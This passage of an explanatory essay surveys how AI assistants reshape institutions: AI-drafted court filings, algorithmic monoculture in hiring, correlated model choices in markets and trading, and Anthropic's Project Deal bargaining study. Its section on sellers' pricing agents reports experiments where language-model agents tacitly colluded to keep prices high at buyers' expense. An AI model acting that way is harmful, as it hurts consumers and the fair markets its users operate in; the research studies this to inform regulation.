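Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes, namely rising household debt and federal agencies that have stopped bringing cases for consumers. It also questions the detector's reliability, since the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not test it on legal documents.

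Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of AI by comparing these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. Self-representation among non-prisoners rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. This comparison rules out causes that affected both groups equally, such as a change in how a district records its cases. It can't rule out household debt, which probably brings few prisoners to court. But the share had stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, including the 2008 financial crisis, so hard times alone had not produced such a jump before. AI probably explains a good part of the increase, though nobody can yet say how much.

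By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. A docket entry records an event such as a motion, a response or an order. There were more cases, and entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3. The share of cases resolved within 180 days hardly changed, so the courts have kept up with the extra work so far, but we can't tell from speed alone how carefully judges can now consider each case.

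### People whom paperwork kept out

Georgetown Law's response objects to describing people without lawyers as a burden. Many of them have turned to AI because they could not afford other help. The Hessian report describes a similar problem in Germany, where lawyers rarely take welfare cases because the standard fee is too low. Without an AI assistant, these claimants would often have no help.

Many of their complaints are also justified. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, cites figures from German welfare and lawyers' groups on disputes with job centres, the offices that pay basic income support. Emergency court applications in the first seven months of 2026 were 125% higher than a year earlier. In 2025, about a third of completed lawsuits led to a full or partial correction of the decision. Among successful objections, which people make to the job centre before going to court, 51%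 succeeded because of the authority's errors or omissions. The groups campaign for claimants, and one of them blames harsher decisions for some of the hardship. Even so, when errors are this common, paperwork that discourages complaints also leaves unlawful decisions in place.

Easier drafting gets more people into court, but there is little sign yet that it helps them win. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that US complaints with signs of AI drafting came from first-time filers more often than other self-written complaints did, which suggests that new people are getting in and that habitual litigants aren't responsible for all of the increase. However, courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with signs of AI and 53.6% of the others, and those with signs of AI won no more often. Shah and Levy's figures for all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days are more encouraging.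 Outright losses fell from 19% to 13% and settlements rose from 20% to 23%, while dismissals rose only from 60% to 63%.

In the office example, suppose assistants bring in 3,200 citizens whom paperwork had kept out. With 4,000 people filing once each, staff read 480 filings instead of 800, so fewer people get a hearing. A random 480 of the 4,000 will still give officials a fairer picture of the town if the original 800 filed mainly because they write easily. But if those 800 filed because they had the most at stake, officials will hear from fewer people overall and from fewer of those most affected. Reading everything would take 4,400 hours, five times what the office has.

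### How an office can respond

Governments had explicitly responded to flooding in 56% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made filing harder in 14, and redesigned a small part of the service in 13. The main options differ in how quickly they work and whom they shut out.

| Response | Speed | Who loses access | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|---|
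| Fees | Fast where the office already takes payments | People with little money | Long filings, well-funded campaigns |
| Rate limits | Fast if the office knows who is filing | People with several genuine complaints | Long filings |
| Identity checks | Fast where digital identity exists, otherwise slow | People without the right documents, or with reason to stay anonymous | Many people filing once each |
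| More staff | Slow, because it needs money and training | Nobody directly | Demand that keeps growing |
| AI triage | Fairly fast for single steps, slow for whole decisions | People whose filings the system misjudges | Legal limits on automated decisions |

A rate limit works best against repeat filing. If the office in the example accepts one filing per citizen, staff can once again read all 800 without extra hours. To enforce the limit, though, the office has to know who is filing. A fee that starts with the second filing would also discourage repeats and keep the first filing free, but the office would still have to identify filers. A flat fee on every filing avoids that requirement, so it is easier to introduce, but it puts a greater burden on the poor.

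Adding staff helps little if citizens respond by filing more. If the office doubles its hours to 1,760 and citizens keep filing five times each, staff can read 1,360 filings. But if citizens can file without limit, they will each send about 22 filings instead of 11, and staff will read about two in total instead of one. Likewise, faster sorting helps a great deal while the number of filings stays fixed, but hardly at all if people respond by sending more. No real public would send 22 filings each, but the example shows why added capacity works better with some limit on filing.

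Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes the point in general terms. If V is the number of submissions, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' time, proper review requires

V × L ≤ C.

If the workload V × L grows by 30% a year and capacity doesn't otherwise grow, doubling C delays the overload by only 2.6 years. A binding limit on submissions stops V from growing but doesn't limit L, so an office with long filings also needs a limit on length. Naito hasn't fitted the model to any real institution, and 30% growth can't continue forever because the number of people with complaints is limited. The model is most useful for an office whose workload is still rising fast.

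AI could cut both sorting and reading time. If each of the 800 citizens sent five filings and sorting each one still took 0.1 hour, staff could read them all only by spending no more than about seven minutes on each. The Hessian report suggests that software could shorten long briefs to the essential facts and check their references, while judges keep the decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that any such system becomes a high-stakes filter. If it is biased, it can weaken some people's submissions and strengthen others', and even a claimant whose own assistant has served her perfectly has no protection against that.

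In Germany, one proposed response is to charge fees. The Hessian report argues that free access encourages hopeless cases and that legal aid could protect people who can't pay. In November 2026, the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-generated emergency applications, possibly including a "protective fee", the newspaper taz (2026) reported. Legal aid would soften the effect, but claimants usually have to apply for it, which gives officials another application to process. People who go to court in an emergency because they can't pay the rent would also struggle to pay a fee first.

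Schmitz and colleagues conclude from precedent that such responses will probably be enough to stop most flooding. Public offices have survived earlier surges, including mass comment campaigns, and the strain so far is modest by comparison. But they did not measure how well the responses in their dataset worked, and one they describe as apparently effective, the Australian fee, never became law.

Their conclusion is also about keeping offices running, which is only part of what self-government needs. A fee that halves filings counts as a success by that standard, even if it drives away the people officials most need to hear from. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect "flood gates" of this kind to shift representation towards people who can clear bureaucratic hurdles. Schmitz and colleagues agree that barriers worsen access, but think governments may still choose them because little else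 is available once a surge has begun.

The alternatives that exclude fewer people take preparation. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments check now which services are exposed, connect the most exposed ones to digital identity systems and clarify which responses the law allows. A German judges' association, the NRV (2026), has proposed digital filing with built-in help for people who go to the social courts. If such a service asks for the relevant facts in a short form, a claimant no longer needs to write well, and an assistant that helps her fill it in accurately also saves the court time.

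## When many decision makers rely on the same adviser

Software that sorts letters or shortens legal briefs advises the officials who use it, and several offices may well buy the same product. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision makers relying on the same algorithm or on very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out the harvest if every field holds the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that even without such a disaster, sharing an adviser can make ordinary decisions worse, even if the adviser is more accurate than anyone who relies on it.

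Their model is about hiring, as is most of the later research. Hiring is a convenient case because employers compete for the same people, and many employers already buy their screening software from the same few vendors.

### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hiring

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. They agree on what makes a good hire but can't observe it directly, so each relies on a ranking that may be partly wrong. Each firm chooses between its own recruiter's ranking and an algorithm's. The recruiters make mistakes independently of each other. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its ranking, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

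Suppose there are three candidates, and only one of them is any good. The two kinds of ranking place her as follows.

| Place of the good candidate | Recruiter | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The firm that goes first hires the good candidate with probability 0.50 if it uses its recruiter and 0.56 if it uses the algorithm. The second firm's chance depends on what both firms use. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires a weak candidate half the time, leaving the good one available. The second firm then hires her if its recruiter ranked her first (0.50) or ranked her second behind the weak candidate already hired (half of 0.30, or 0.15). Its overall chance is therefore 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.325. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires whoever the algorithm ranked second, so its chance is 0.24. By the same reasoning,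 the second firm's chance is 0.286 if it uses a recruiter and the first firm used the algorithm, and 0.34 if it uses the algorithm and the first firm used a recruiter.

Each firm is equally likely to go first or second, so we average its chances in the two positions.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 0.4125 | 0.393 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.45 | 0.40 |

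Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. The good candidate then gets a job with probability 0.80, compared with 0.825 if neither firm had adopted it.

The algorithm is better than a recruiter at putting the good candidate first, but it is as likely as a recruiter to put her last. Two firms that both use the algorithm hire its top two candidates, so they miss her 20% of the time. Two firms with separate recruiters miss her only 17.5% of the time, because the second recruiter sometimes corrects the first one's mistake. The same thing happened with Ana and Ben's letters to the town office, where each gained from using an assistant but both ended up worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver.

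They prove that such an algorithm exists however accurate the recruiters are, as long as the rankings meet two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must still be better, on average, than its second. And a firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. If one firm uses it, the other does better with its own recruiter, because an independent opinion is more useful than a copy. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the second firm would do equally well with either. At that point, firms that share the algorithm do only as well as a firm that uses a recruiter against a rival with the algorithm. But a firm with a recruiter does better when its rival also uses a recruiter, because that rival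 takes the best candidate less often. Both firms would therefore be better off without the algorithm. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if they had both used recruiters.

The result depends on the pattern of ranking errors. Under one standard model of these errors, Plackett-Luce, sharing an algorithm has no effect. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates and another common pattern of errors where a firm does better by copying its rival's algorithm than by using an equally accurate recruiter. An accurate enough algorithm also removes the problem. In the example, sharing would beat two separate recruiters if the algorithm ranked the good candidate last less than 17.5% of the time.

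### How large the loss can be

The loss in the example is about 3%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with a 4% loss, and one with three firms where the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Losses this small would be hard to notice in practice. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than it gains, sharing the algorithm can in principle turn a total gain into a total loss.

The price of anarchy is the best achievable total welfare divided by total welfare in the worst equilibrium. In the example, total welfare is highest, at 0.843, when just one firm uses the algorithm. The worst equilibrium gives 0.80, so the price of anarchy is about 1.05. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) prove that it is never more than 2 if no hire has negative value and the rankings are reasonable in a sense explained below. This limit holds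 for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. (The Kleinberg who co-wrote the 2021 paper is Jon Kleinberg.)

To see why, consider the people the firms hire in the best arrangement. In the equilibrium, some of them may already work for other firms by the time their employer in the best arrangement gets to choose.

- If those people account for at least half of the total value, the equilibrium is at least half as good as the best arrangement, because somebody hires them there too.
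- Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in people who would still be available. Each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect to hire someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, what the firms already have must add up to at least as much.

The word "expect" in the second case is justified only under a condition. A firm that switches may find that someone higher on its new ranking is still available, and it then has to hire that person. This should help the firm, but it could hurt the firm if the ranking is strange enough. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore require a condition called stochastic consistency. For any two candidates and any two places in the ranking, with everyone else's place fixed, the ranking must be at least as likely to put the better candidate higher as to put her lower. Most standard models of ranking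 errors meet this condition, and so do both rankings in the example.

Without the condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, though Kleinberg and colleagues call their own example of this unrealistic. They also cover milder violations, which matter because language models have known biases. If the right order is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the price of anarchy is at most

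1 + 1/(1 − δ)².

That is about 2.2 when δ is 0.1, and 5 when δ is 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues find their result reassuring, but a bound of 2 still allows half of the possible value to be lost. They show that the loss can get arbitrarily close to half as the number of firms grows. In their example, one shared ranking always identifies the best candidate but orders the rest at random, while another reliably lists both good candidates near the top. The firms can get stuck using the first ranking and miss the second good candidate. The better arrangement here is also a monoculture, so the worst case comes from sharing the wrong adviser.

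The bound also assumes that the available advice stays the same. If the firms dismiss their recruiters after adopting the algorithm, the best achievable result gets worse too, and the ratio won't reflect that loss. But firms don't have to follow a shared ranking mechanically. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) shows that welfare can improve greatly when firms use the ranking strategically.

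### Whether sharing an algorithm shuts people out

These results measure only the quality of the people hired. Critics of monoculture have worried more about the people every firm rejects. Creel and Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself, but becomes one when the same algorithm excludes the same person from opportunities across a whole sector. People make mistakes too, but as Creel's summary for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025) explains, different people usually make different ones, so someone whom one recruiter misjudges can hope for better from the next. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) introduced a measure of how often separate systems fail the same individuals, and found support for the idea that shared components make this more common.

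Evidence from real job applications now supports the critics. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All used pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations. If each position had independently turned down the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been roughly 0.02%, though some positions were stricter than others. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

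Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the agreement may have been correct. They compare their results with an earlier study in which rejections by 108 large US firms looked independent. But that study used fictitious applications designed to be about equally appealing, so the firms had little difference in quality to agree on.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the exclusion objection for a simpler reason. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.) If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job however the firms rank them. A candidate who narrowly misses out at one firm is next in line at another that uses the same ranking, because the person ahead of her has left the pool. With three candidates, two jobs and purely random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three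 chance of going without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

Hedden and Raghavan give a similar reply to the worry that a shared algorithm could exclude an entire social group. Separate algorithms can also exclude a group, even if not all of them are biased against it. Someone whom every algorithm ranks second can end up without a job, because each firm may have a different favourite. Sharing one algorithm is worse if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, but it can be safer if none is. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find in a single algorithm. The pymetrics data partly support this, since researchers could study 156 employers through one vendor. However, combining all the positions hid disparities against Black applicants. The overall figures looked acceptable, but Bommasani and colleagues found disparities large enough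 to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines in 10.6% of positions.

Hedden and Raghavan are right that sharing an algorithm doesn't by itself destroy jobs. The critics' best response is to ask who goes without a job. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, accept that the number of jobs is fixed and model a market with many firms. When the firms judge independently, an applicant gets a job if just one of them scores her highly enough. As long as very large errors are rare, her best score across many firms is a good measure of her ability, so the firms together hire almost only the strongest applicants. When the firms share one score, a single error can leave a strong applicant without any offer.

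Peng and Garg also find a benefit for applicants. Anyone whose shared score is high enough gets offers from every firm and can take her favourite, so those who find work are happier with it on average. A strong applicant may therefore have to choose between a better chance of getting her favourite job and a better chance of getting any job.

A shared algorithm may also reject the same people repeatedly. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. They give much the same answer to the worry that a shared algorithm reduces people's agency by leaving them no way to learn from a rejection and do better at the next firm, which they think applies only to a caricature. But pymetrics was close to that caricature. It let applicants play its games only once every 330 days and reused the results for each new application,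 so someone who played badly once could be judged on that result for almost eleven months.

Valuing agency gives no general reason to prefer separate algorithms, though. Separate evaluations favor people who can afford to apply many times. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions figures showing that applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. In response to the worry that a single algorithm gives everyone the same target to game, Hedden and Raghavan argue that an applicant facing many algorithms may still find it worthwhile to game one of them. If firms averaged the algorithms' scores, gaming any one algorithm would achieve less.

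### What independent judgment adds, and whether an ensemble can replace it

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Together, independent advisers know more than any one of them does, which is why two recruiters beat the algorithm in the example. Independent advisers are also more likely to try different things. Suppose a town has two clinics, and everyone asks the same assistant, which recommends the one with the better record so far. If the better clinic is unlucky with its first few patients, the assistant will send everyone to the other one, and nobody will discover the mistake. If the town had ten assistants with separate records, all ten would have to be misled for this to happen.

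Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this. With two options and enough users, people who rely on one shared record are less likely than people who rely on several separate records to generate the evidence that identifies the better option. The result assumes that everyone always picks whatever looks best at the time. But large platforms deliberately test options that look worse, and even a few users who ignore the advice can provide the missing evidence.

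Hedden and Raghavan propose using an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgments of many. In the hiring example, if one ranking combined both recruiters' rankings with the algorithm's as well as possible, and all three made their mistakes independently, the good candidate would have about a 0.865 probability of getting a job, higher than under any of the other arrangements. Their simulations with 1,000 candidates show the same pattern. The ensemble produced the best hires, separate judgments were nearly as good, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse.

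An ensemble therefore resolves the objection in theory, but someone has to keep making the judgments it combines. Firms adopt an algorithm largely to avoid paying recruiters to rank every candidate, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat that purpose.

Replacing the recruiters with several AI models would be cheaper, but the models may be too similar. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten language models from ten providers to choose between pairs of applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the models usually chose the other person. If the models had chosen at random, this would have happened about 1% of the time. It happened 5.6% of the time with the raw models and 17.3% after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

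Most of the increase seems to come from agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer would want. But when the researchers gave the same profiles different graduation dates, older applicants had an exclusion rate of 20.1%, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. The models were fairly small and were given short profiles instead of full CVs, so the figures may not hold for the products employers use. Still, buying products from different companies doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent.

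*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that training several models on the same data also has limits. Retraining can help when a model fails someone because of chance events during training, but not when the data contain nobody like her. Suppose one qualified person in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group. A random sample of 1,000 people will miss the group entirely about 37% of the time, while a sample of 5,000 will miss it about 0.7% of the time. When the sample misses the group, every model trained on it may reject the same qualified person, and an ensemble of those models would then reject her too.

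### When the adviser serves citizens

Hiring has two features that limit the damage from a shared adviser, and public decisions often lack both. One is that firms can't all hire the same person, so some have to look further down the ranking. Citizens face no such limit. If the residents of the forest town ask the same assistant about five plans for the site, they can all support the same one. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would probably exclude more in such settings, such as film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. If the assistant wrongly rates a plan as poor, that plan could lose everyone's support, and the town might never try it and discover the mistake.

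The other feature is that a firm gains by finding someone whom its rivals have overlooked. The bound of 2 relies on this, because the proof assumes that a firm that switches to a better source gets the benefit itself. Suppose that 1,000 residents vote on the forest, and all of them follow the same mistaken forecast about the town's water supply. A resident who takes the trouble to check the forecast still loses the vote 999 to 1. Nobody gains by seeking better advice alone, so this is an equilibrium however much the town loses, and no bound applies. Journalists, campaigners and opposition parties have more reason to check, since one of them could change hundreds of votes by exposing the error. A town with such people can tolerate many voters relying on the same assistant.

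The hiring models also assume that everyone wants the same thing. Peng and Garg suggest that sharing one ranking may do more harm where firms' needs differ, because a shared ranking gives less weight to strengths that matter only to some firms. An assistant that respects autonomy helps here because it can give Ana and Ben the same facts about the forest, leave their values alone, and help them reach opposite conclusions. Protecting each user's values in this way also preserves disagreement about values across the town, but it does nothing about a factual error that all the users share.

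Finally, suppose an ensemble always picked the plan that served the residents best. Welfare would be as high as possible, so the price of anarchy would be 1. But collective self-government also requires a society to work out what it wants through institutions it can hold accountable, and residents who only approve the ensemble's answers may become unable to tell when one is wrong. However, a shared adviser could make public decisions easier to challenge, for the same reason Hedden and Raghavan think bias is easier to find in one algorithm. Residents would have one known source to examine, though they would need the right to inspect it and some way to get it changed. The hiring models don't include such rights, because a firm in them never has to justify its choice to the people it turns down.

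## Markets in which assistants trade and bargain for their users

Besides giving advice, some assistants can search for a product, bargain over it and close the deal. A user who willingly delegates those steps keeps her autonomy in the sense used so far, but how good a deal she gets still depends on other people's assistants. They crowd each other out if they all pursue the same product as hers, and she may pay more if the seller's assistant is better than hers.

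### Assistants that make the same choice

A language model could, in principle, predict that others will make the same choice and choose something else. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models do this. They gave 301 people and 16 language models 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward if they matched another participant of the same kind, and a third group earned one if they differed. People could win a $1 bonus, while the models were only told in their prompts that there was a reward. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

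| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models did respond to the reward for differing, but people were much better at it. If a model gives answer r with probability p_r, two independent copies match with probability

Σ p_r².

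Suppose there are six possible answers, and a model gives one of them half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. Two copies of the model will then give the same answer 30% of the time. If they chose evenly among the six, they would match 17% of the time. If the model were instead paired with one that follows the same pattern but has a different most common answer, the two would match 14% of the time, which helps explain why different models clashed less often than copies.

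The models' written reasoning was mostly sound. When they had to give different answers, they usually looked for an obscure one, but two copies often found the same one. They also had enough alternatives to choose from. When Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Developers could therefore fix much of the problem by building in a random draw.

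Results also varied widely between models. When rewarded for differing, copies of Gemma3-27B still matched 93% of the time, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1. The experiment dates from November 2025, so newer models may do better.

### How market rules can spread demand

Naming a city is free, and assistants learn nothing when their choices clash, but in a market, popular options sell out or become more expensive. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market to see whether this leads assistants that first choose alike to choose differently. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made the choices for 50 shippers, each with one load a day for 30 days. For each load, the model ranked three of 20 carriers from a list showing prices and, usually, customer ratings. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room for it.

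On the first day, OpenAI's models sent between 34 and 38 of the 50 requests to the same carrier. The models from Anthropic and Google also made that carrier their most common first choice. Loads averaged 16 tons, so 38 requests came to roughly 600 tons, more than eight times the 70-ton daily maximum for any carrier.

The simulation then adjusted each carrier's price by the rule

new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (demand ÷ capacity − 1)],

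within a floor and a ceiling. At eight times capacity, a price rises by 70% overnight. Shippers responded by trying cheaper carriers, including newcomers with no ratings, which could then earn some. Earlier work on online reputation had suggested that newcomers would stay shut out. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the extreme agreement on day one came from the models, while the market's rules determined how much of it lasted.

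The platform's design also affected how concentrated demand was. With models from two of the three companies, demand became much more concentrated once each shipper could see more than about ten carriers. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, which is roughly what the service was worth to them minus what they paid. Splitting the shippers among the three companies' models had no clear effect, and neither did shuffling the lists of carriers or showing which carriers were popular.

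This seems to conflict with the naming experiment, where pairing different models reduced clashes. The results probably differ because no city is a better answer than another, so each model defaults to its own usual answer, whereas any competent method of choosing favors a cheap and reliable carrier. A simple scoring formula with no language model also concentrated demand strongly. With only five to ten runs per condition, though, the study could have missed a modest benefit from mixing models. The simulated ratings were also honest, and a carrier's quality never affected its deliveries, so real crowding could do more harm.

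Rising prices can have this effect only where people pay. The only price the overloaded public office could raise was a fee, which would keep out people with little money.

### Crowding among small investors

Field evidence is starting to appear. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang that found signs of monoculture in cryptocurrency trading once traders had access to generative AI. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) used 21 unexpected ChatGPT outages during trading hours in 2023 and 2024 to study US shares. For each share, it compared every five-minute interval in an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

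During ChatGPT outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, which suggests that some of them were using it to trade. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern accounted for 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17% at other times. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% and firm-specific volatility by 12.1%.

According to He, small investors make many mistakes, which largely cancel out if they are independent. When investors get similar advice, their mistakes coincide and move the whole market. When ChatGPT was working, price movements after small investors' sales tended to reverse within days, a sign of overreaction. Yet He also cites research showing that ChatGPT helps individual investors trade on better information. Both findings can be true, in which case each investor is better informed but the market is less stable.

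The study has no data on who used ChatGPT or what they asked, and investors may have switched to other assistants during outages. Less trading alone could make prices less volatile, although that wouldn't easily explain why market-wide volatility fell so much more than firm-specific volatility.

Experiments on whether AI trading agents copy others give mixed results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people did, and another study in which models copied analysts' ratings. Agents that copy less can still crowd into the same trades, because agents with similar training can reach the same decision without seeing each other.

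Regulators also can't judge the risk just by counting the models in use. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran simulated markets with five traders from each of three families of small models. When they added explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs, one family's traders became much more active while the others traded less. That family's share of orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although the mix of models had not changed.

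### Sellers' assistants that keep prices high

Shippers lose when their assistants all pick the same carrier, but sellers can gain when their assistants all settle on the same high price. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without any agreement, each expecting that a price cut would lead the others to cut theirs.

Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price and $6 at the competitive price. A seller who undercuts the other earns $14 for one day, and from then on both charge the competitive price. Let δ be how much a seller values a dollar tomorrow relative to a dollar today. Keeping the price high pays if

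10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. Patient sellers therefore keep the price high, as long as each would notice if the other undercut.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had shown that language-model agents can reach collusive prices without being told to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they still do so when the sellers differ. Their agents, mostly built on DeepSeek-R1, set prices repeatedly without knowing how demand worked. The researchers varied the agents' patience by telling them to maximise profits over longer or shorter periods.

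| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one older learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, and so did having four or five sellers. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. If one seller buys a large model and another buys a small one from the same company, they may therefore collude about as well as two sellers with identical models.

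How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most older pricing algorithms end up pricing near cost in such a market. Language-model agents that were given the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high when they faced each other. When agents worked from summaries and set a range of prices for 25 periods at a time, prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator who checks only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

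These are still laboratory markets. The best field evidence that Keppo and colleagues cite is about older software that German petrol stations used to set prices. The software raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

Each assistant has served its own seller well, at the buyers' expense. More information doesn't reliably protect buyers. Shippers gained when they could see how much room carriers had left, but sellers colluded less when one of them had less market data. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify who sees which information.

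### If firms and states have representatives too

Buyers could respond by getting assistants of their own. But Kulveit (2025), the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that even if everybody had an AI representative faithful to them, this would not be enough to prevent the outcome described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

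Kulveit expects firms and states to get AI representatives too, and whoever spends more on computing power can have stronger ones. Big firms can already hire better lawyers than most people can, but those lawyers are human, and an individual sometimes outsmarts them. Kulveit expects this limit to disappear once firms can buy more AI reasoning. Even if all representatives were equally strong, a firm's could share information and follow one plan, while citizens' representatives would serve people who want different things. People's share of power could then fall even as their own assistants become more useful.

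The argument depends on how much extra computing power improves bargaining, and Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of this. The effect probably varies with what is being negotiated. Even a very capable assistant can lower the price of a used bicycle only so far, but a stronger assistant can find much more to use in a lawsuit with thousands of documents.

One reply is that the state could give every citizen an equally powerful representative, and these could debate under fixed rules, like a parliament the size of the population. This would remove the advantage of money inside the debate, but the state would also have to limit the stronger representatives that firms and rich people could buy for use outside it. Even with equal representatives, people would not bargain as equals, since someone who owes rent can't wait for a better offer the way someone with savings can. The proposal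 also assumes a state that already wants to empower its citizens. Kulveit thinks such a state is necessary in any case, so this reply supports much of the original argument.

Another reply is that citizens' assistants could coordinate far better than people can. A hundred tenants with the same landlord rarely manage to negotiate together, but their assistants could compare leases and agree on a joint demand in minutes. This works best when people share a goal, so it helps a divided electorate less. Public information can partly replace coordination, though. In the freight market, shippers did better without forming a group once the platform showed them how much room each carrier had left.

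Kulveit still thinks personal representatives help at the margin, since a world in which only firms and states had good representation would be worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* also recommends developing them.

### What happens when one side has a better assistant

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal representation with real people and belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a $100 budget. AI agents then did all the bargaining without checking back with anyone.

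The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know about this difference. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to actual exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

An Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences were substantial. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

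If the two effects simply add up, moving both sides from Haiku to Opus changes the price by

2.68 − 2.45 = $0.23.

Each side has a reason to pay for the stronger assistant, but once both do, the price hardly changes. Better assistants could still help everyone by finding more worthwhile trades. In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. But the all-Opus market that counted had slightly fewer deals than the four-market average of about 196, so some of the Opus users' extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users.

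Afterwards, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked what they thought. Participants rated deals made by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

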